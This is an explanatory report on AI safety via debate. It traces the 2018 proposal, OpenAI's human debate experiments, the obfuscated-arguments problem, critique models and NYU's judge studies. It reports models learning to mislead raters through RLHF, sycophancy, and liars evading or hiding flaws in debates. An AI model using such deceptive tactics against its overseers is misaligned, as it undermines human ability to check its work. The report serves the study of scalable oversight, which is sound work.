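# Did academic studies keep AI safety via debate alive after OpenAI deprioritized it?

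## What is AI safety via debate, and what would keeping it alive mean?

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer or check alone. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner, and training rewards the winning side. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* while they worked at OpenAI.

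OpenAI's experiments on debate ended around 2020 with a serious problem unsolved. Researchers at universities, Google DeepMind and the British government have worked on debate since. How much credit each deserves depends partly on what "keeping it alive" means, which is hard to define without knowing what debate was for.

### The problem with human feedback

AI companies train their models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, or choose between pairs of them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer. This works when a good result is easy to recognise, even if it is hard to produce. For example, you can see whether a robot has done a backflip without knowing how to make it do one.

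When the rater can't tell whether an answer is right, training rewards whatever looks right. A mild case reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* lists this among several changes that may together have caused the flattery. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

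*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines errors that are harder to notice than flattery. People had a few minutes, typically three to ten, to check a model's answers to questions about long stories and its solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the model better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the stories and 18.3% on the programs. They would presumably have caught more errors with more time, but training needs a great many ratings, and longer checks would make them more expensive.

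More time won't help if the work is beyond the person checking it. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The agent might compute statistics for hundreds of subgroups and report only the most surprising one, and even an expert could struggle to see this from the finished paper. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that humans cannot evaluate unaided. Debate is one of several proposed solutions.

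### One debate, step by step

Irving and colleagues explained the method with a person who wants to know where to go on vacation.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. In the original proposal the debaters choose their answers and may even agree. Many experiments assign the answers instead, one correct and one incorrect, so that the researchers can count how often the judge ends up with the correct one.
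3. The debaters take turns. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks.
4. Either debater can show the judge a small piece of evidence from material too long for the judge to read, such as the line on a web page that gives the processing time. The judge has to be able to trust this piece. If two debaters argue about a coin flip and nobody ever shows the judge the coin, the argument is worthless.
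5. The judge decides which debater said the most true and useful things. Alice has no reply about the passport, so Bob wins.
6. Bob gets a point and Alice loses one. Training then shifts the model towards the kind of play that won. Alice and Bob are normally copies of one model, which learns from both sides of the table.

After training, the user can take the model's answer without running a debate each time, on the theory that a model whose answers were repeatedly attacked in training has learned to open with ones it can defend.

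The judge in this example heard very little, and nothing about Bali's beaches or Hawaii. The complete case for Bali is a huge tree of points, replies and replies to replies, and a debate follows only one branch. Irving and colleagues argued that one branch is enough if both players are strong, because each will steer the debate towards the other's weakest point. They compared debate to Go, where an amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves but can watch two professionals play one game, count the score and make a fair guess at who is better.

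In some research, "debate" means that several AI models discuss a question and vote to get better answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this practice from debate in front of a judge, and only the judged kind descends from the 2018 proposal.

### The central bet

An obvious objection is that debate rewards models for being convincing, which is also why human feedback goes wrong. In debate, the opponent is supposed to prevent this. Irving and colleagues rested the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater who lies will usually lose to one who points out the lie, and honesty becomes the best way to win. The researchers admitted that training an AI to be as convincing as possible still sounded dangerous, and that their attempts to remove the unease seemed to make the method worse.

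An informal game at OpenAI gave them some reason for optimism. Two people looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was, in front of a judge who could not see it. Each debater could reveal one pixel, and the honest player usually won. If the honest player says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, the liar has to call it something else, perhaps a blade of grass, and then the pixels above and below should be green too. Each lie needs further lies to support it, until the two sides disagree about a single pixel and the honest player reveals it.

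In the paper's one formal experiment, which used no people, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed. Between them they revealed six pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. However, the debaters could not lie about a pixel and could test moves on the judge in advance, so the result may not carry over to people arguing in English.

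So the bet contains two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. Leike and colleagues (2018) asked them separately a few months later in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.

People may judge debates badly, because someone who hears a false claim they already believe may stick to it whatever the other side says. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell suspected that the effect of debate depends on whether a judge's ability is above some threshold. Judges above it would be able to follow arguments they could never have come up with, and debate would correct their biases, but below it debaters would learn to exploit those biases and debate would make things worse. Nobody knew whether people were above the threshold. In *Safety at OpenAI* (2019), his slides for a talk, Irving placed humans close to it and called the threshold idea itself mostly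 an educated guess.

The other question is whether honest play wins when the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues had an encouraging mathematical result, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving's slides contain a simple example of what can go wrong without it. Alice says there are no black swans, because if there were, Bob could find one. Bob says he can't find one, but that this proves little. Even a perfectly fair-minded judge couldn't decide who should win, because that depends on how good Bob is at finding swans, which the judge has no way of knowing.

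### Why debate needed social scientists

Irving and Askell concentrated on the human judge. In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so they proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. This would be a pure social science experiment that required no expertise in machine learning. The AI safety field had many machine learning researchers but too few people trained to run such experiments, and in their announcement on OpenAI's website, Irving and Askell invited social scientists to apply for full-time jobs at the company.

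Each experiment tested whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. Such a test is hard to design because the experimenters must know the correct answer, the judge must not, and the wrong answer must be plausible. The debaters must also know more than the judge, who still needs some facts to check. A full proof must be too long to fit into the debate, because otherwise the honest side could write it out.

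Skilled liars are also hard to find. A physics expert has years of practice explaining physics but probably none misleading people about it, so the honest debater might win only because the dishonest one is an amateur at lying. Irving and Askell had a similar worry about the cat-and-dog game. A judge could ask both players to name as many details of the photograph as possible in 15 seconds, and the human liar would struggle, though an AI might not.

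They also tried a few debates between experts at OpenAI on theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, they let the judge interrupt with questions, and every judge who read the transcript got it right. Two informal debates are weak evidence of how well people can judge, but they suggest that small changes in the rules matter. They also suggest that anyone with willing participants and some experimental training could do this kind of work, and most universities have both.

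### Who has worked on it, and what would count

Five institutions matter most to debate's later history. OpenAI invented debate and ran the early experiments. New York University (NYU) ran experiments with human debaters and judges, and later trained models to debate, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Anthropic is an AI company now led by Dario Amodei, one of the three inventors of debate. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published both theory and experiments, including *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used debate to train a large model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a government body with roughly 100 technical staff, and Irving is its chief scientist.

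"Kept alive" could mean at least five things for such a group, and the evidence for each is different.

The plainest sense of keeping debate alive is that somebody was working on it in every year after OpenAI's experiments ended. In a March 2026 interview, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government*, Irving regretted years in which "nothing was happening" and said he had failed to get the work started at DeepMind. But he was speaking off the cuff about a project he wished he had pushed harder, and the dates of papers are a better guide to whether work continued.

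Another test is whether the work produced new evidence about whether debate helps. Negative results count, and Irving and Askell thought an early one would be valuable because it would leave time to try other methods. A success rate counts only if there is something to compare it with. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that human judges were right 57.6% of the time after a debate, which would look poor on its own but was an improvement from 41.3% before it. Other studies compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer.

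Another test of whether debate stayed alive is progress on obfuscated arguments, the problem on which OpenAI's experiments ended. A dishonest debater can make a long argument that both sides know is flawed, although neither can find the faulty step. Better judges won't fix this, so a solution probably requires new debate rules. In a list of open research problems, UK AISI describes every set of rules so far as insufficient in some way.

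Debate could also be kept alive by having a place in an institution's plans and budget. It had one at OpenAI in 2019, when one of the company's safety teams worked on debate and the company was advertising jobs. It has one now at AISI, where the alignment team's May 2025 research agenda uses debate as the worked example and offers grants for the open problems. Institutions can plan for a method well before they have results to support it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) described for AISI how a developer might one day use debate to argue that a system is safe, but said that nobody could yet make the argument convincingly.

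The hardest test is whether the work would have gone on without the universities. If a company or a government would have taken up debate anyway, university studies may have added a lot without having kept it alive. Irving, for example, took his interest in debate from OpenAI to DeepMind and then to AISI, none of which is a university. But the institutions overlap. Jacob Pfau signed the AISI safety case as a member of both AISI and NYU, and Li and colleagues come from two American universities and Google DeepMind. It may not be possible to say whether work like this would have happened without any one of the institutions involved.

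None of the five quite distinguishes sustaining an agenda from setting it. A group sustains an agenda by continuing to work on questions that someone else posed. It sets the agenda when its work changes what others ask or how they measure it. For example, to imitate superhuman debaters before any exist, Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that experimenters give the debaters information that the judge can't see, so that extra knowledge stands in for better reasoning. A university that runs this experiment with stories instead of photographs is sustaining OpenAI's agenda, even if the experiment is very good.

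The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of problems the institute wants researchers to work on, credits Irving and Askell for many of its questions. It also asks for new human debates with cross-examination, an OpenAI rule from 2020 meant to stop debaters from winning through ambiguous language. One reason it gives is that more recent experiments, such as NYU's in 2023, had left the rule out. The question came from OpenAI, but a gap in the university work led AISI to revive it.

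## Did OpenAI stop working on debate, and why?

OpenAI's experiments with opposing debaters ended around the turn of 2021. The company doesn't seem to have announced that it was dropping debate, so the evidence that it deprioritized the work comes from what its researchers published, what they said afterwards and where they went. The people who ran the last experiments said fairly clearly that they moved on because they had found a way for a dishonest debater to avoid defeat, and no change to the rules seemed to stop it.

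### Letting the liar change the story

The handwritten-digit experiment in the 2018 proposal already hinted at a problem. The large gain in judge accuracy depended on making the liar name a false digit at the start and stick to it. When Irving and colleagues let the liar win if the judge settled on any wrong digit, the honest player's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels, and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four.

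Most of the successful lies claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, probably because they could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. If honest players could have revealed empty pixels too, they could have proved that a stroke of the supposed 8 was missing.

The test was hard on the honest player in one respect, since an image counted as a win only if that player beat all nine possible lies about it. But each debater chose its pixels by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game before every move, without any training. The experiment therefore tested the rules of one small game and left open whether training would produce honest debaters.

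### Physics debates between people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people arguing in words, instead of programs using pixels. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, described the results early the next year. Debaters who understood physics well argued over puzzles from a book called *Thinking Physics*, in front of judges who didn't. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same.)

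The team first planned a conventional study in which online pieceworkers would read finished debates. The researchers would compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines: their accuracy before reading anything, and their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might support the right answer or a wrong one. The second baseline is close to what later researchers call consultancy.

The workers rushed, which made the data poor. But the debates still didn't work reliably when the team brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour judging. The researchers replaced the statistical comparisons with a target that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They wanted honesty to have an obvious advantage, which they could check quickly after each change to the rules.

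This made sense for designing rules, but it left others few results to compare with their own. The team's write-ups list problems and fixes but give no figure for judge accuracy. Beth Barnes, one of the main researchers, later told Filan (2021), host of a podcast on AI safety research, that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what they had done. It was closer to adjusting a game until cheating stopped working.

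Evasion was the first big problem. In a free-form debate, the liar could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or answer with another question. In one debate about icebergs, the honest side asked whether the answer would change if the ice had varying density. The liar asked what "varying" meant and added a new question to regain control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

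The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. Each debater supports an answer with a few short claims and can object to the other's claims. Each later round covers one disputed claim from the round before, until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

Barnes and colleagues illustrated the rules with prime numbers. A liar claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The honest debater objects, and the argument moves to the liar's claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The liar gets to five by counting three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". The judge now has to think about only a few numbers.

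But "between 5 and 10" may or may not include 5. If it does, there are two primes in the range, 5 and 7, but the liar has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, there is only one. The liar wants to use the first meaning when the honest debater attacks the count and the second when the honest debater attacks the addition. In the physics debates, "the iceberg" caused the same problem because it could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it. Each argument was limited to 250 characters, so honest debaters were ambiguous too, and judges couldn't simply punish vagueness.

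The fix for ambiguity was cross-examination. When an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If its answers contradict each other, the opponent can show the judge. This in effect restores the rule that had made the digit game so hard for the liar.

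The human debaters had to improvise because no one can save a copy of a person. If an answer surprised the opponent, the two could return to the original statement and replay the debate from there, which required some good faith. Barnes and her colleagues also designed a version with teams of two, in which a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate would answer the question, but they had not tried it when they wrote up the 2019 work. They thought cross-examination helped in practice, although they had only a few examples.

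By the end of 2020 the debate rules had become quite elaborate. Judges had to pass a test of attention and reasoning but get at least one easy physics question wrong, to make sure they didn't know too much. Debaters could give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to examine next. An honest debater who knew where the mistake was would use this to expose it, win the debate and get the points back. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument would keep losing points without finding a mistake.

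All this assumes that the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes found a case where that assumption failed when she played both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt further from one of two pipes. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the liar, she could use a well-known principle about pressure in moving fluids to argue that they differed. As the honest debater, she was pretty sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

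She could have told the judge about the perpetual motion machine and hoped that it sounded more convincing. But then the judge would have to weigh two complete arguments against each other in a subject the judge doesn't understand, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, so it must have smaller prime factors, but nobody knows what they are.

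Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any such factors. The honest debater says yes, describes a test for prime numbers and proves that the test works. The liar says no and makes two claims, that there is no such factor smaller than some number X and that there is none larger. The liar picks X so that both claims seem equally likely.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but not which one. Anyone who could reliably tell which one for every X the liar might choose could factor the number. So the honest debater has to guess, and the liar then splits the remaining range in two and repeats the process. The liar can likewise say that the honest proof contains a mistake but that they can't find it. In both arguments, the judge hears one side say that a step is correct and the other say that it has a small chance of being wrong.

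The same trick works without cryptography. To defend a false claim, F, the liar picks a statement A that neither debater can decide, and asserts both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is wrong. If A is false, the first is wrong, and if A is true, the second is wrong, because a true statement can't imply a false one. The liar then defends each assertion in the same way, with new statements that neither debater can decide. This makes four assertions, only one of which is wrong. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 assertions and still only one mistake.

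Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one mistake. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the mistake, and would have to check 500 for an even chance. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that anyone who can do this much checking doesn't need a clever debate. Both sides could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step.

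Long arguments are less of a problem when they can contain some mistakes and still reach the right answer. If a 1,000-step argument would lead to the wrong answer only if 100 steps were mistaken, 20 random checks would find a mistake about 88% of the time. Unfortunately, a single mistaken step is enough to make many arguments fail.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think the judge could just distrust long, fragile arguments, because honest arguments can look the same. They wrote out parts of some honest arguments about the physics puzzles and had about 30 steps before they were halfway through. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

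The researchers didn't expect the RSA argument to fool anyone for long, because the honest debater could explain that factors are very hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. The physics arguments worried them more. As far as they could tell, a liar could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and a layperson wouldn't find it suspicious. An expert might feel that it was an odd way to approach the problem, but that feeling comes from having solved many similar problems and is hard to justify in a debate.

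Barnes and Christiano now thought that even strong debaters might not be able to find the weak point in a very long argument, and that a judge could essentially trust only conclusions the debaters had enough computing power to verify. If they were right, debate was much weaker than its inventors had hoped.

Irving and others had raised the theoretical possibility of such arguments years before. Barnes and Christiano added the observation that people could often produce them in ordinary language, though they had not tested this in a controlled way. Barnes told Filan that they had convinced themselves by looking over a number of examples, but that the finding was "really not very solid" and others shouldn't necessarily believe it.

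### Why the researchers moved on

Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. One was to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find mistakes. The other was to rely less on argument and find ways to trust what a model has learned from data, even when it can't justify each conclusion step by step. They had been thinking about the second, and thought machine learning experiments or theory would probably be better for studying it than experiments with people.

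This was not advice to stop doing human debate experiments. A few months later, Barnes was hoping that somebody would test whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. She warned that a failure to fool people wouldn't settle much, because people rarely practise this kind of deception and AI systems trained to win debates might become very good at it.

Barnes wasn't going to run the test herself. By April 2021 she had stopped working on debate but was still at OpenAI, so her departure can't be why the work ended. She later left and founded METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to METR's profile of her, *Beth Barnes*, her work at OpenAI included checking code-writing models for misalignment before release and evaluating methods of oversight.

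Paul Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021. He had led its alignment research since 2017, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Answering readers' questions in *AMA* that spring, he said he left mainly to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He would probably have left sooner if Irving's move to DeepMind hadn't put Christiano in charge of the alignment team. Many of the colleagues he talked to had also left. He didn't cite a decision by OpenAI to abandon debate, and he remained fairly enthusiastic about the company's alignment work, which continued under Jan Leike.

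The researchers also disagreed about what debate was for. Barnes told Filan that she mostly didn't expect anyone to train AI systems with debate, and she thought Christiano didn't either. They expected to use something more like iterated amplification, a related method in which a person splits a hard question into parts, AI assistants answer the parts, and a new model learns to imitate the whole team. Debate has much the same weaknesses and is easier to study, because one debate needs three people while a large tree of subquestions might need thirty. Barnes said Irving was more inclined to think that people would really use something like debate.

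For Barnes and Christiano, finding a deep problem was a large part of the point, so once they believed they had found one, they could apply the lesson elsewhere. A researcher who wanted a working debate system would have had more reason to keep trying. The better-documented explanation for why the work stopped is that a small group lost confidence in the method and then dispersed. "Deprioritized" fairly describes the outcome, but it suggests that managers ranked debate below other projects.

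### From debate to critique

OpenAI kept working on a simpler method related to debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write criticisms of summaries to help human raters look for flaws. Some of these researchers had also worked on debate. William Saunders had built the web interface for the physics debates, and Long Ouyang had been one of the main researchers on the 2019 experiments.

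In one example, a model summarised the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the summary should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game. Raters who could see the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than raters who worked alone. Seeing the criticisms also helped raters find the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to be misleading. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were better at criticising even their own summaries.

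The 2022 critic models worked like a debate that stops after the first objection. In the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues described a system that points out flaws in answers, then flaws in those criticisms, and so on, with a full debate as the natural limit. The 2022 models had no opponent, and they learned by imitating criticisms people had written rather than by being rewarded for winning. Saunders and colleagues suggested models that critique other models' criticisms as a possible next step.

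They also found a problem similar to obfuscated arguments. A model could sometimes tell that a summary was flawed without being able to write a criticism that said why, and for summaries this gap stayed about the same size as models grew. The cause may be different, because a critic might know where the flaw is and fail to put it into words, while neither debater in an obfuscated argument can find it. But in both cases, the judge is told that something is wrong by someone who can't point to the flaw.

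The task was also fairly easy. Raters needed about ten minutes at most and could do it without help, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that people can't evaluate at all. Still, OpenAI's researchers had not given up on debate. They described the results of human debate experiments, including those by Barnes and Christiano, as generally mixed, and they named debate among the schemes that researchers could now test with real models.

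Two OpenAI projects from 2024 continued in this direction. One trained critics to find errors in code written by other models. These critics helped people, but as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out, critics can also invent problems. In a debate, the other side can answer a false accusation, whereas a person with a lone critic has to work out whether the criticism is true without hearing a defense.

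The other project used a prover-verifier game. A strong model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, some meant to be correct and others meant to fool a weaker model, which learned to tell the two kinds apart. With an honest role, a dishonest role and a weaker judge, the game is closer to debate than the critics are. But the honest and dishonest solvers never reply to each other, which is how debate is supposed to expose lies.

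By then, much of OpenAI's research on overseeing stronger models had moved into its Superalignment team, set up in July 2023 under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. The papers on code critics and prover-verifier games came out that summer, so they are better evidence of what OpenAI's researchers were doing before the break-up than of what the company planned to do next.

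OpenAI has since put money into the Alignment Project, a research fund led by UK AISI whose list of open problems includes debate. Christiano has also returned, though not as a researcher. In September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its safety committee to support oversight of the company. When the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment, it credited him with foundational work on RLHF and did not mention debate.

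## What did New York University's experiments with human judges find?

Researchers at NYU published three studies in 2022 and 2023 on whether debate helps human judges. The first two found no benefit. In the third, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single adviser who might be lying. The margin of error is about as large as that 10-point difference, so the result is only tentative evidence that debate helps.

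### Reading time as a stand-in for expertise

All three studies took their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly old science fiction stories. Pang and colleagues built it to test how well language models understand long documents. To get questions that nobody could answer by skimming, they paid writers extra for ones that people with unlimited time got right but most people with 45 seconds got wrong. About half of the final questions met this standard.

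The dataset also met Irving and Askell's conditions for debate experiments. Anyone can become an expert on a question by reading the story, and anyone who hasn't read it can be the judge.

Samuel Bowman, who led the NYU group, described the plan in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (April 2022). Reading a story takes about 20 minutes, and the group wanted to know whether people could reliably answer hard questions about it without spending that time.

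### Two studies in which arguments didn't help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) began with the simplest version of debate in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and wrote short arguments, half for the correct answer and half for a tempting wrong one. Each argument came with one to three quotes from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they argued for, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers because they are harder to defend.

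The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds for each question. They could always look through the story, sometimes on its own, sometimes with the writers' quotes, and sometimes with the quotes and both arguments.

The quotes helped judges a little, and the arguments added nothing. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that hurried readers often chose and careful readers rated the most tempting. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotes, and 71.7% with the quotes and arguments. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. These judges did about as well as those who had read the arguments.

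Bowman thought this result should barely change anyone's opinion of debate. The two writers worked separately, so the one defending the wrong answer never had to answer objections. Christiano replied to the post that he strongly suspected longer debates could handle these questions, and that he would change his view significantly if they couldn't.

Barnes was more pessimistic in the same discussion. She had tried debates about a short story herself and didn't expect them to work reliably. Readers often get an impression from a story's style or wording without knowing exactly where it came from. An honest debater in this position is right about the story but can't show the judge why.

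That autumn the group added a second turn. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers replied to each of the existing arguments. To get better judges, the researchers tried out 32 people and kept the best 16. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain if they weren't sure.

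The arguments still had no statistically significant effect. When abstaining paid only a little, judges with just the story and the quotes were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, while judges who also read the arguments and replies were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers made abstaining more attractive, judges were right 66.7% of the time without arguments and 64.7% with them, and made about the same number of mistakes either way.

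Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate is not a helpful format for this kind of question, although it might be for highly technical ones. However, the debates were very short. Each argument received one reply, from a different writer, and nobody had to defend the argument against it. The judges could also get most of the questions right by skimming the story and reading the quotes, which left less room for the arguments to help.

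### A longer debate about a hidden story

The third study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), kept the questions but changed nearly everything else. The judge could no longer see the story. The judge also took part in the debates, which had no fixed length.

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on NYU's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. Nobody judged two questions about the same story, because the first debate would have given away part of the plot.

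In each debate, the judge first read the question and two possible answers, and estimated how likely each was to be correct. Both debaters then wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. After that, the judge and the debaters took turns. Debaters could write up to 750 characters at a time, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. The judge could ask questions or demand particular evidence, and decided after each round whether to continue.

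The researchers also had to stop judges from spotting the liar in other ways. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the software showed the judge each new statement only after both debaters had finished.

Judges competed for a place on a leaderboard. Their score for a debate was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Suppose a judge asks for two extra rounds and ends up 90% sure of the correct answer. The logarithm of 0.9 to base 2 is about −0.15, and the two extra rounds cost 0.10, so the score is −0.25. If the judge is 90% sure of the wrong answer instead, *p* is 0.1 and the score is −3.42. A judge who says 50% at the start and goes home gets −1.

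The scoring rewards judges for reporting what they really believe, because it heavily penalizes false confidence. It also deducts a little for each extra round, which discourages judges from reading the whole story by requesting more and more quotes. The deduction is small enough that a judge who is 90% sure should ask for another round if it will raise their confidence to about 92%.

Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer, with no penalty for length. A penalty would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

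### Consultancy

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, an interactive baseline similar to the single-explanation one that OpenAI had planned in 2019 and then dropped. Julian Michael, one of the lead researchers, said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the study introduced consultancy as a baseline for measuring progress on debate.

The judge questions one adviser, who has read the story and defends the wrong answer half the time. The judge knows which answer the adviser is defending but not whether it is correct. The adviser can write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge gets as much text per round as in a debate.

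The researchers meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates a model that knows more than they do and is trying to mislead them. A judge who always believes the adviser will be right half of the time, so the judge has to question the adviser successfully to do better. However, a real model might be right much more than half of the time and might not be trying to deceive anyone. Beating consultancy therefore doesn't show that debate would beat RLHF as companies use it. In *open consultancy*, the adviser instead chooses which answer to defend.

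Michael and colleagues published one question that they had run both ways. In the story *The Cool War*, a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells weapons to two Cuban agents, and the question is why. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats. The wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans, and the story contains a very good quote to support it, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that he favours "any disturbance close to the United States."

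The dishonest debater used this quote, and after the first round the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% probability. But the honest debater could quote later passages in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car and the Cubans, after their arrest, complain that a fat little Russian has framed them. After three rounds the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer.

The consultancy lasted eleven rounds. The adviser defended the wrong answer and kept returning to the same quote. The judge was suspicious, asked what evidence the other side would use, and demanded the first and last 500 characters of the story. The adviser admitted that the police had arrested the Cubans but left out the invoice in the car and the complaint about the fat little Russian. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence and noted that the adviser could be hiding evidence.

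The researchers chose this example because it worked out neatly, so it illustrates how debate is supposed to help but can't show how often it does. The judge in the consultancy asked sensible questions but had no way of knowing which passages were missing.

### The results

The study included 413 sessions. In some, the language model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or adviser, but the judges were always people.

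| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Judges were more accurate in human debates than in human consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. But in every setting except human debate, the average judge would have scored better by answering 50% at the start and stopping. Judges in human consultancy lost 1.24 points on average, and extra rounds can account for only about 0.2 of that. Most of the rest came from judges who were confident and wrong.

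Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing, probably because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges did worse when GPT-4 defended the correct answer than when it defended the wrong one, perhaps because an obvious lie is easy to recognise, while an honest adviser who argues badly leaves the judge in doubt. GPT-4 also repeated itself in debates. About 35% of the text it quoted was text it had already quoted, compared with 3% for people.

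Michael and colleagues saw a hopeful pattern in these numbers. When skilled people argued instead of GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. If this continues, debate will become more useful as AI systems get better at arguing. But two points are weak evidence of a trend, and the difference between GPT-4 and people was not statistically significant in either format. GPT-4 and college debaters also differ in more than skill. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, which would make it unusually bad at lying for its general ability.

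### How solid is the ten-point gap?

The main result depends on 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and it is easy to work out roughly how much chance could have affected it. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 154 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 96) ≈ 0.054

or 5.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 10.5 points, so a 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 20.5 points. Debate might be twice as helpful as the headline figure, or it might not help at all. Michael and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Unrounded accuracies and a slightly different formula are enough to put the result on the other side of the line.

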